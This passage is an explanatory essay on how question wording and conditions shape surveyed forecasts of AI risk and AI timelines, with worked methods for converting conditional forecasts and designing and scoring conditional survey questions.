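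These answers fit poorly with the argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the answer to a narrow question sets a minimum for the answer to a wider one. By that reasoning, the loss-of-control answers imply a risk of at least 10% from AI of any kind, but the median answer from people asked about AI of any kind was 5%. Grace's conclusion that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance avoids the problem because it uses the lowest of the three medians.

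The 100-year limit is a weaker test than it looks, because someone who expects HLMI by the middle of this century may think most of the danger falls within the next 100 years and could coherently answer 5% to both questions. The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, but a drop of that size could be due to chance. A ten-year limit would have been a much stronger test.

Headlines often narrow the event further. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on the claim that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. But respondents' estimates also included futures in which people survive without any power. Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability they meant for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

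### "Extremely bad" outcomes

Nearly everyone who answered one of those questions also answered a conditional one. AI Impacts told them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and asked how good or bad its long-run impact on humanity would be. Respondents divided 100% among five kinds of impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

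The condition should have raised this number. If a researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, gives AI-caused extinction an 8% chance, and thinks only HLMI could cause it, then her probability of extinction given HLMI is 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. Her answer should be at least 10%, because "extremely bad" also covers disasters short of extinction. In the survey, however, the mean was lower on the conditional question (9%) than on the plain extinction question (16.2%). Extinction caused by AI less capable than HLMI could explain some of the gap, but probably not much of it.

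The question format is a more likely cause. Fox and Levav found that people who are unsure tend to start by giving each option the same probability, then adjust. A forecaster choosing among five kinds of impact would start at 20% for each, while one asked whether AI will cause extinction would start at 50%. If the format did this, its effect was much larger than any effect of the condition.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that not every researcher accepts that HLMI will be built, and that when a question assumes it will be, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that people will quote such answers without mentioning the assumption. But the assumption didn't inflate the survey's numbers, because the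 questions without it had higher mean answers.

### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 survey's forecast was a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. AI Impacts called the second milestone full automation of labour and asked 774 people about it. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

A machine that can do every task can presumably do the tasks that make up any job. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and it could arrive earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Some people dispute this because a job may involve more than its tasks, a point one LEAP report author made in the comments on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Still, it is hard to see what else in a job would take 69 more years to automate.

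The law of total probability gives a rough idea of whether the "no disruption" clause, which only the HLMI question had, could explain the gap. The forecast for full automation was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so it was probably about 15 or 20% by 2047. The HLMI forecast for that year was 50%, given no disruption. If the two events are the same and a disruption would rule them out entirely, the clause could account for the drop from 50% to 20% only if respondents thought a major disruption before 2047 was 60% likely. If a disruption merely made automation harder, they would have to think it even more likely. Few AI researchers can have believed that, so the clause explains at most a small part of the 69-year gap.

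The questions asked before the one about full automation are a more plausible cause. AI Impacts first asked this group when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had them name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, while people who answered about "every task" had to think of hard cases for themselves. Some respondents may also have pictured companies replacing their workers, although AI Impacts told both groups to ignore adoption.

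### Naming the year or naming the probability

One format of the HLMI question asks for years and the other for probabilities, but both should produce the same forecast. Someone who names 20 years for a 50% chance should answer 50% when asked about 20 years. In the 2023 survey, however, forecasts from people who named years reached 50% after 17 years, while forecasts from people who gave probabilities reached it after 34.

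Scope insensitivity could produce this gap. Suppose a respondent doesn't spread her answers out enough in either format. Asked how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years, she writes 20%, 30% and 50%, so her 50% date is 50 years away. Asked how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, she writes 5, 15 and 30, so her 50% date is only 15 years away. AI Impacts also found later dates from the fixed-year questions in its earlier surveys. It doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

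People who supply the year themselves may also be more likely to fall back on a familiar one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" in past predictions, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were made, though the dataset was limited. The 17-year answer falls in that range, unlike the 34-year answer.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

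The largest wording effect comes from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Alongside the tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% for the graduates, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

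In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same public sample first read ten examples of probabilities. The examples included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then gave the risk as "1 in X" by filling in a value for X.

| Median chance by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
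|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The Institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. A box for a percentage encourages people to give a number between 1 and 99. The "1 in X" format, which people associate with lotteries and lightning strikes, encourages smaller answers, and so do the examples of rare events. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of format and examples. It would also help to give some people examples of common events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five, because a list that includes lightning strikes may lead respondents to think a tiny answer is expected.

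The lower figure is no more believable than the higher one. An asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one before 2100 is about 1 in 1.3 million. If one in ten such impacts would cause human extinction, the risk from asteroids alone is 1 in 13 million, which is higher than the graduates' figure for all causes combined. Most of the graduates probably had no number in mind and based their answers on cues in the question.

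AI's share of the total extinction risk barely changed, from two fifths in the percentage answers to half in the "1 in X" answers. People who can't say how large a risk is may still have a steady sense of how it compares with others. The evidence for this is thin, though, because AI extinction is part of total extinction, so a coherent person has to put it lower. Comparisons between separate dangers seem less steady. In percentages, the graduates gave extinction from AI and from nuclear war the same 2%, but in a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, 42% of Americans picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and 4% picked AI.

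### The dispute over the 5%

Critics of AI surveys see the 750,000-fold gap as a warning about every small probability that experts report. *A major flaw* cites both it and the gap between tasks and occupations, and argues that asking a question in only one wording can't show how much the wording matters. Others worry that the figure people quote to show that AI experts take extinction seriously might have been 1 in 50,000 if the experts had been asked for odds.

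The LEAP report author who replied to the post thinks it conflates the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities with the general effect of phrasing, and added that the Institute is testing framing within LEAP. Another Institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect 1,000 times smaller than the graduates' would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

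Grace answered the criticism in October 2025, in the *FAQ*. Her main points were these:

- Somebody who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. It's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%.
- If 5% really means less than 1%, then the many answers of 10% and 50% need explaining too. It would be strange if they were also confused attempts at a tiny number, and equally strange if they were sincere and almost nobody sincerely meant 5%.
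- Researchers have observed the effect only once, and it is extreme. Even if it is real, answers given as "1 in X" may not be the more reliable ones.
- People who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers. If examples of rare events reliably lowered estimates, further thought should have lowered theirs.

She also stresses that the medians are stable, at 5% or 10% on every version in every year. The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the subject.

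The first point counts against rounding but not against anchoring. The graduates' median was also 5% when they answered in percentages, so people can evidently answer 5% without a settled belief near that number. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the average graduate, but nobody seems to have published the same experiment on them.

Her point about the whole distribution is stronger. The 25th and 75th percentiles of answers to the plain extinction question were 19 points apart, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. It is hard to believe they meant one in a million. Experts elsewhere have also been willing to give very small numbers. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, given slow progress, at 0.08%. This is only indirect evidence about AI Impacts' respondents, who were different people answering a different question.

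Similar answers to two questions are reassuring if the questions mean nearly the same thing, but they are a sign of scope insensitivity if one question describes a much narrower event. AI Impacts asked for percentages in every version of its questions, so agreement among the versions can't show how people would have answered in odds.

Another critic, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. His complaint is reasonable, because two respondents may have imagined quite different things. But specifying a mechanism would not necessarily lower the estimates, since the version that named loss of control got the highest ones. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't answer her invitation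 and suspects that busy senior people are underrepresented, a problem that rewording the question would not fix.

### Which conclusions survive

The exact figure of 5% is not reliable. AI researchers' mean estimates for roughly the same outcome ranged from 9% to 19%, depending on which cause the question named and how many answer boxes it had. A difference between 5% and 8% is too small to be meaningful.

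The order of magnitude of AI researchers' forecasts probably holds up when the question changes, though that of the public's does not. The researchers' medians stayed between 5% and 10% across several wordings and three surveys, and the top quarter of their answers is high enough to make a median of one in a million very hard to believe. The AI experts in the XPT also lend some support, with a median forecast of 3% for AI extinction by 2100 after months of discussion. However, 42% of the XPT's specialists had been to effective altruism meetups, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. A true median below 1% remains possible until somebody asks AI researchers for odds.

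Rankings are reliable only when the people being compared answered the same question in the same format. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the XPT's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. That ranking is reliable, but a ranking of the public against the superforecasters is not, because the graduates surveyed put the chance of AI extinction at 2% in one format, about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and at 1 in 30 million in another, more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' figure.

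In the AI Impacts survey, the median risk was higher for loss of control than for AI as a whole, even though the second includes the first. This isn't evidence that loss of control is the bigger danger, and subtracting one median from the other wouldn't give the risk from other causes. For the same reason, when two surveys ask about a risk with and without a condition, a difference of less than a factor of two may come entirely from their wording.

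The direction of change in the forecasts is reliable, but neither 2047 nor 2116 is a reliable estimate of when machines will be able to do all human work. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. Even the group that gave the later HLMI dates in 2023 forecast 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The size of the change depends on the question, and the average date for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier.

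Forecasters' track records can't settle which level is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. The Institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the topics it wanted to study next in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

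## Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader also needs the probability of the condition and the probability of the event if the condition fails.

### The steps

1. Write down the condition in the words that respondents saw, and the period it covers.
2. Estimate how likely the condition is to hold over that same period. A forecast of war by 2035 is not enough for a question about 2047.
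3. Estimate the chance of the event if the condition fails.
4. Combine the numbers using the law of total probability.
5. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest inputs that seem defensible, and report the range and where each input came from.

The result is the reader's own forecast, because it mixes the experts' answer with numbers from elsewhere.

A rearranged version of the law makes the fourth step easier to do in one's head:

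P(A) = P(A|C) − P(not C) × [P(A|C) − P(A|not C)]

To get the unconditional forecast, a correction is subtracted from the conditional one. The correction is the chance that the condition fails, multiplied by how much lower the forecast would be if it failed. If either number is small, the conditional forecast needs little correction.

### HLMI by 2047

AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science continues undisrupted. Suppose a major disruption before then is 15% likely, and that HLMI would still have a 10% chance of arriving by 2047 if one happened. The unconditional forecast is 0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 44%. By the shortcut, it is 50% minus 15% of a 40-point difference, or six points lower. Other inputs give:

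| Chance of a major disruption by 2047 | HLMI 0% likely despite it | HLMI 10% likely | HLMI 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | 48% | 49% |
| 15% | 42.5% | 44% | 47% |
| 30% | 35% | 38% | 44% |

The right-hand column is more plausible than it looks, because some disruptions would begin after HLMI had arrived. If machines can do every task by 2035 and a war breaks out in 2045, that future contains both HLMI and a disruption. Suppose a disruption is equally likely to begin at any time between 2023 and 2047 and would end AI research for good. The survey's forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 then imply that HLMI would arrive before the disruption in about 26% of disrupted futures. Using 26% instead of 10% for the chance of HLMI in a disrupted future raises the unconditional forecast from 44% to 46%.

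Later dates need a larger correction because the chance of a disruption builds up over time. A 15% chance over 24 years is about 0.7% a year, or less than 3% by 2027. Removing the condition would therefore lower the survey's 10% forecast for 2027 by at most 0.3 points, compared with six points for 2047.

A small drop in probability can also delay the 50% date by years. If the conditional forecast rises by one point a year after 2047, and the yearly risk of disruption stays the same, the unconditional forecast doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

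### Finding the missing numbers

War is the disruption with the most usable estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a third world war at 15%, with individual answers from 10% to 40%. In their comments, the forecasters mention several time spans, including 2035, 2050 and "the next ten years", so the 15% can't be used directly in a calculation about 2047. One forecaster noted that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 20% by 2050. At a steady yearly risk, that implies roughly 16% between now and the end of 2047. This is close to the 15% in the example, but the 16% covers only one kind of disruption.

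Other war forecasts fit less well. Harvard's Belfer Center describes a survey of experts and superforecasters about large-scale nuclear war by 2045. The date is nearly right, but the researchers counted only wars that kill at least 10 million people, and a much smaller war that cut off Taiwan's chip exports could set AI research back for years. *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger's analysis of the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, cites forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, which experts gave a 20% chance and superforecasters 9%. Part of that risk comes from advanced AI itself, and a catastrophe caused by HLMI could not have delayed its arrival.

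For pandemics, the nearest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's biology experts, who put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of virologists. Treated as yearly rates, these give a 6% or 27% chance of at least one such epidemic in the next 21 years. Neither is a good estimate of disruption to science, because both leave out natural pandemics and use a threshold of 100,000 deaths. That threshold is far too low, since Covid-19 killed millions of people without stopping AI research.

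The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI release by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. A government could restrict a release without slowing AI research, or slow research without meeting the forecast's definition of a restriction. The Institute did not count the US suspension of foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because Anthropic had already released them.

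These numbers are good enough to choose a row in the table, but not to choose between 42% and 44%. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2016) reports that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even in shorter-range forecasts. It also reports that a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated the advantage experts did have.

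### Dangerous capabilities under two policies

In the Delphi study, the experts' mean probability that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% under pragmatic mitigations. If those were the only two possibilities, the forecast would be:

| Chance of business as usual | Chance of pragmatic mitigations | Catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
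| 90% | 10% | 20.6% |
| 75% | 25% | 19.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 16.8% |
| 25% | 75% | 14.4% |

For this risk, a reader who is very unsure about policy can still say "between 14% and 21%". For others, whether the risk passes the 10% mark that Saeri and colleagues use depends on the weights. Competitive dynamics, at 16.6% and 7%, stays above 10% only if business as usual is at least 31% likely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) said that the panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, but did not mention business as usual in that sentence. That summary would be fair only if business as usual were nearly certain.

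Because these figures are means, not medians, applying the same weights to every expert gives exactly the panel's mean forecast under those weights.

The calculation requires scenarios that cover every case, but these two leave out repeal and costlier measures. Suppose business as usual and pragmatic mitigations are each 40% likely and something else is 20% likely. The two scenarios contribute 0.40 × 21.5% + 0.40 × 12% = 13.4%. The remaining futures could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so the total lies between 13.4% and 33.4%. A reader who puts the risk in those futures between 5% and 40% can narrow the total to between 14.4% and 21.4%.

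The result will also be off if the experts imagined each policy as imposed from outside. The imaginary expert who was unsure how dangerous AI is gave interventional forecasts of 10.4% without regulation and 3.7% with it. Weighting these by the 38% chance of regulation gives 7.9%, but her unconditional forecast was 5.5%. The average is too high because she expected governments to regulate mainly in the futures where regulation would help most.

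### A major harm event by 2035

In the ninth wave of LEAP, experts estimated the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62%. Given that such an event occurs, the median estimate was a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

This conversion doesn't require an estimate for cases where the condition fails, because an event that hasn't happened by 2050 can't have happened by 2035. The chance by 2035 is 0.62 × 0.50, or 31%, and the chance by 2031 is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%. For superforecasters, who gave 70% by 2050 and the same conditional probabilities, the results are 35% and about 18%.

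The 31% assumes that respondents took the condition to mean a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. The Institute's summary gives the odds "conditional on a major AI-driven harm event occurring", without repeating that deadline. If respondents took this to mean an event at any time, the 50% should be multiplied by the chance that one ever happens. Someone who put that chance at 80% would get 40% by 2035.

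The second is that 31% is a product of medians, so it may differ from the panel's median forecast for 2035, as it did for the three invented experts. The Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median. It did something similar in the same wave when it calculated AI's share of total catastrophic risk for each respondent.

Metaculus forecasts suggest that LEAP's 16% figure for 2031 may be low. In *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 36 forecasters gave a 25% chance of an event that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. Any such event would also pass LEAP's threshold, so LEAP's figure should be at least as high. With thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion, the Metaculus forecast was 75%, but that is harder to compare because a $1 billion loss is far too small to count for LEAP. The Metaculus forecasters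 are a small, self-selected group, and both questions were about malfunctions, while LEAP's panel also considered deliberate attacks.

The panel's AGI forecast also has two parts, an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median year of 2050 if that happens. On the same condition, the median expert gave 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the Institute's heading, and doesn't reach 90% this century.

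### Forecasts on an assumed interest rate

Central banks have the same problem with their inflation forecasts. Inflation depends partly on the interest rate the bank sets, and the bank sets that rate partly in response to its forecast. Most banks therefore forecast inflation for an assumed path of interest rates.

*The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (Goodhart, 2005) compares three assumptions: the interest rate stays where it is, it follows the path that financial markets expect, or it follows a path chosen by the bank's own committee. Often nobody expects the rate to stay where it is. For example, a bank that has been hinting at higher rates may publish a forecast that assumes no rise. The Bank of England began emphasising the market path in August 2004, but Goodhart found that this path predicted rates more than four quarters ahead less accurately than assuming no change did.

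A forecast based on the interest rate path that the central bank's own committee expects comes closest to an unconditional forecast. Many committees resisted this approach because they would struggle to agree on a path and feared that the public would treat it as a promise. New Zealand adopted it anyway, and Goodhart (2009) notes that Norway and Sweden followed.

Faust and Leeper (2005), in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, explain why conditional forecasts can be hard for the public to use. They imagine a passenger asking a bus driver when they will arrive. The driver knows the trip usually takes 45 hours, but she answers that it takes 48 hours at 60 miles an hour and 40 hours at 80, allowing for a small risk of a crash. The passenger can't work out the 45-hour estimate without knowing how fast the driver is likely to go.

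In their simplest model, the bank's conditional and unconditional forecasts are related by:

conditional inflation − expected inflation = γ × (assumed rate − expected rate)

Here γ is the effect on inflation of a one-point rise in the interest rate. Suppose a bank forecasts 3% inflation if its rate stays at 2%, but expects to raise the rate to 4%, and each extra point lowers inflation by half a point. Its expected inflation is then 2%. Readers could work out that γ is −0.5 from a second conditional forecast, say 2.5% inflation at a 3% rate, but they still wouldn't know that the bank expects a 4% rate. Faust and Leeper tried to work out γ from the pairs of forecasts the Bank of England published, but the results were unreliable, varying widely from one report to the next and often changing sign.

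Professional economists nevertheless read these forecasts as plain predictions. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, say that economists had most often evaluated them by ignoring the condition and applying the standard tests. In the invented example, if the bank raises its rate to 4% and inflation is 2%, a standard test shows a one-point error, although the bank was right about everything. Economists had used such tests to conclude that the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts were good. Faust and Leeper point out that it isn't clear why a forecast that assumes a deliberately unrealistic interest rate should predict well. Faust and Wright devised a test that adjusts for the difference between the assumed and actual rates.

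*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) recommends that central banks unwilling to publish the interest rate path they expect use unconditional forecasts from their models instead of an assumption that may be inappropriate. Central banks can do this because they set the rate and have a fair idea of where it is going, whereas AI researchers have no similar knowledge about the next war.

### Projections under current law

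The US Congressional Budget Office has less freedom because it must build its baseline on current law. CBO (2026) projects that federal debt will reach 120% of GDP in 2036 if tax and spending laws generally stay the same. Its economic forecast also reflects trade policy as of 20 November 2025. Newsday reported that, according to the CBO, higher tariffs would raise $3 trillion, but did not say in that sentence that the figure depends on that trade policy.

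Some analysts publish a second projection under a condition they find more believable, rather than estimating how likely Congress is to change the law. In Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook*, debt reaches 175% of GDP by 2056 under the CBO's rules and 211% if Congress makes temporary tax cuts permanent and keeps paying for current government services. Weighting the two projections equally gives 193%, but that is no more complete than the Delphi calculation, since it leaves out the possibility that Congress raises taxes. The 211% projection is also conditional, though it is probably closer to what budget analysts expect.

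### When to give bounds instead

Sometimes nobody can say how likely the condition is. For example, the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The chance of a slowdown depends on who wins such arguments, so an estimate made in October could be out of date by December.

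The reader can instead work out how likely a slowdown would have to be to change the conclusion, then judge whether it is that likely. If "likely" means 60% and a timely slowdown would rule out a 2027 arrival, the unconditional forecast stays above 50% only if the chance of such a slowdown is less than 17%.

If the chance of the condition is known at least roughly, but nobody can say what would happen if it failed, the law of total probability still gives limits:

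P(A|C) × P(C) ≤ P(A) ≤ P(A|C) × P(C) + P(not C)

With a 15% chance of disruption, the HLMI forecast for 2047 is between 42.5% and 57.5%. The upper limit applies if a disruption would make HLMI certain. A disruption could speed up AI, for example if governments invested heavily in it during a war. A reader who thinks disruptions can only delay HLMI can lower the upper limit to 50%. If she also thinks the chance of a disruption is at most 30%, she can forecast between 35% and 50% without estimating anything else.

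People who control the condition don't need to convert the forecast. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't. Averaging the two forecasts would hide the difference it is trying to judge. Similarly, Faust and Leeper's driver needs the figures for 60 and 80 miles an hour, while the passenger needs the 45 hours.

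## Writing a survey question that contains a condition

Readers who convert a conditional forecast usually have to guess numbers that the survey designer could have asked for. A question such as "How likely is an AI catastrophe, absent regulation?" leaves out nearly all of these numbers, gives no date, and doesn't define "catastrophe" or "regulation". A designer can fix it by making a few choices in order.

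### Choosing and defining the condition

The survey writer should first ask whether the question needs a condition. If readers want to know what will happen, or how worried experts are, as a journalist might, a plain question is easier to answer, and nobody can drop the condition when quoting the result. A condition is useful when readers are choosing between policies (a legislator weighing a bill on AI, for example), when it would reveal why experts disagree, or when it sets aside something the experts know little about.

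The condition then needs a definition clear enough for a stranger to tell whether it held on a given date. "Absent regulation" fails this test because some AI regulation already exists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the frameworks that call on AI developers to assess the risks of their systems, so the survey designer has to name the rule she means.

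McCaslin and colleagues had to do this for 75 questions. They drafted several wordings of each and looked for cases where the answer would be "yes" although the expert's worry had not come true, or "no" although it had. One interviewee had proposed the arrival of AI that plans and understands power, as Carlsmith defines it. No instrument measures that, so the writers named a judge. The answer would be "yes" if Carlsmith said by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. A panel of experts would replace him if he was unavailable. The drawback is that forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the technology.

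Exact thresholds avoid that problem but make a question longer. In another of their questions, the condition was met if AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or met one of three further tests. Respondents have to keep all of this in mind while they forecast something else.

The period for the condition should end before the period for the outcome begins. Otherwise a catastrophe in 2028 could lead to a law in 2029, and the futures with regulation would include a disaster that happened before the law passed.

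Next, the designer decides whether respondents should treat the condition as something they learn or as imposed from outside. "Suppose you learn that no such law is in force" suits readers of the forecasts who want to predict, while "Suppose a coin toss decides whether the law takes effect" suits those who can influence the law.

### Asking for the other numbers

Asking for the probability of the condition, P(c), takes one more question. McCaslin and colleagues left it out of their interviews and wrote in their notes on the method, "In retrospect, we also should have asked for P(c)!" They included it in the surveys that followed.

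A respondent's forecast if the condition fails can be calculated from three other answers: her unconditional forecast, the probability she gives the condition, and her forecast if the condition holds. McCaslin and colleagues therefore did not ask for it. Their survey software asked respondents to revise their answers if the first three implied a negative probability.

Asking for all four is safer because a little rounding can badly distort the implied number. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, the chance of no law at 80%, and the risk without a law at 6%. Her implied risk with a law is (5 − 0.8 × 6) / 0.2, or 1%. If she had written 5.5% instead of 6%, it would be 3%. With all four answers, the designer can also run the range and sum tests. In a later survey, McCaslin and colleagues showed each superforecaster the unconditional forecast that their conditional answers implied,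 which lets people notice a conflict while they still remember their reasoning.

Respondents should answer the unconditional question first and then estimate the probability of the condition, before they have to suppose anything. Everyone should then answer both conditional questions, one supposing that the condition holds and one supposing that it doesn't, in random order.

Respondents should be able to revise their answers at the end, and the researchers should publish both the first and the revised answers. After working through 16 combinations of events, two of seven superforecasters in the conditional-trees study raised their unconditional estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. At least half a year had passed since their first answers, so news about AI may also have changed their minds.

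### Four questions in place of one

The rewritten survey starts with two definitions. A licensing law is a US federal law that forbids companies from releasing their most capable AI models until a government agency has approved them. An AI catastrophe is an event that kills at least a million people within a year and would not have happened without AI. A panel named in advance decides whether either has occurred. The questions are:

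1. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe between 1 January 2030 and 31 December 2040?
2. What is the probability that no licensing law will be in force on 31 December 2029?
3. Suppose you learn on 1 January 2030 that no licensing law is in force. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe between then and 31 December 2040?
4. Suppose you learn on 1 January 2030 that a licensing law is in force. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe between then and 31 December 2040?

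The death toll replaces a word that could mean anything from a stock-market crash to extinction. "Regulation" becomes one law in one country, and respondents make their own forecasts of state laws and foreign rules, as they would in the unconditional question. "Absent" becomes "suppose you learn" so that respondents treat the missing law as evidence. The dates put the law before the catastrophe, but they leave out disasters before 2030, which need their own question. Respondents should be able to enter 0.02%, since a form that accepts only whole percentages makes them round tiny risks up to 1% or down to zero.

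A coherent expert might answer 2%, 75%, 1.8% and 2.6%. Her estimate of the risk is higher with the law than without it because she expects Congress to pass one only if AI has already frightened people. If the survey is meant to inform a legislator, the designer should reword the openings of questions 3 and 4 so that a coin toss on 31 December 2029 decides whether there is a law. The same expert might then answer 2.3% without the law and 1.4% with it. These answers can't be averaged to check her answer to question 1, so the survey should include both versions of questions 3 and 4 if there is time.

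### Scoring a conditional forecast

Researchers who pay for accuracy need a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 100%.

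*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without the square, as an example of an improper score. Under it, someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she does better by exaggerating.

Researchers can use the Brier score for a conditional forecast by applying it only if the condition comes true. Forecasters still do best by answering honestly because, as *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) sets out, the conditional probability has the lowest expected Brier penalty given the information it assumes. But this incentive weakens as the condition becomes less likely. If the condition has a 5% chance of holding, a careless answer adds only a twentieth as much to the forecaster's expected penalty as it would on an unconditional question.

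Researchers can also rarely score forecasts that depend on unlikely conditions. If a survey contains 40 forecasts, each with its own 5% condition, researchers will be able to score about two of them. If the forecasts share a condition, researchers will be able to score either all of them or none. The economists in the Karger survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, so their predictions for that scenario will probably never be scored.

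McCaslin and colleagues told interviewees to choose events that were at least 10% likely. People kept proposing dramatic, improbable events, so the researchers later wondered whether the threshold should have been higher. A higher threshold would make more forecasts testable but would exclude some of the events that worry policymakers most.

Forecasts about imposed conditions are even harder to score. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *ForecastBench-Sim* that the world has only one timeline, so nobody sees what would have happened without an intervention.

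### Questions that will not resolve for decades

Experts who forecast the year 2100 won't collect a prize for accuracy, so Karger and colleagues paid for effort. They gave economists and AI experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work and offered $500 prizes for the best written reasons. These payments encourage careful explanation, but a persuasive argument can support a bad forecast.

Another approach is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict one another's judgments. For example, each of two separate panels could earn more the closer its answer came to the other's median. If the panels can't communicate, each can probably best predict the other's answer by carefully examining the same evidence. Forecasters can be paid within weeks, but the method penalises a forecaster who is right when everyone else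 is wrong.

A third approach is to ask about earlier events that would make the distant outcome more or less likely. Researchers can score those forecasts sooner and check whether people change their minds as they said they would.

### Conditional trees

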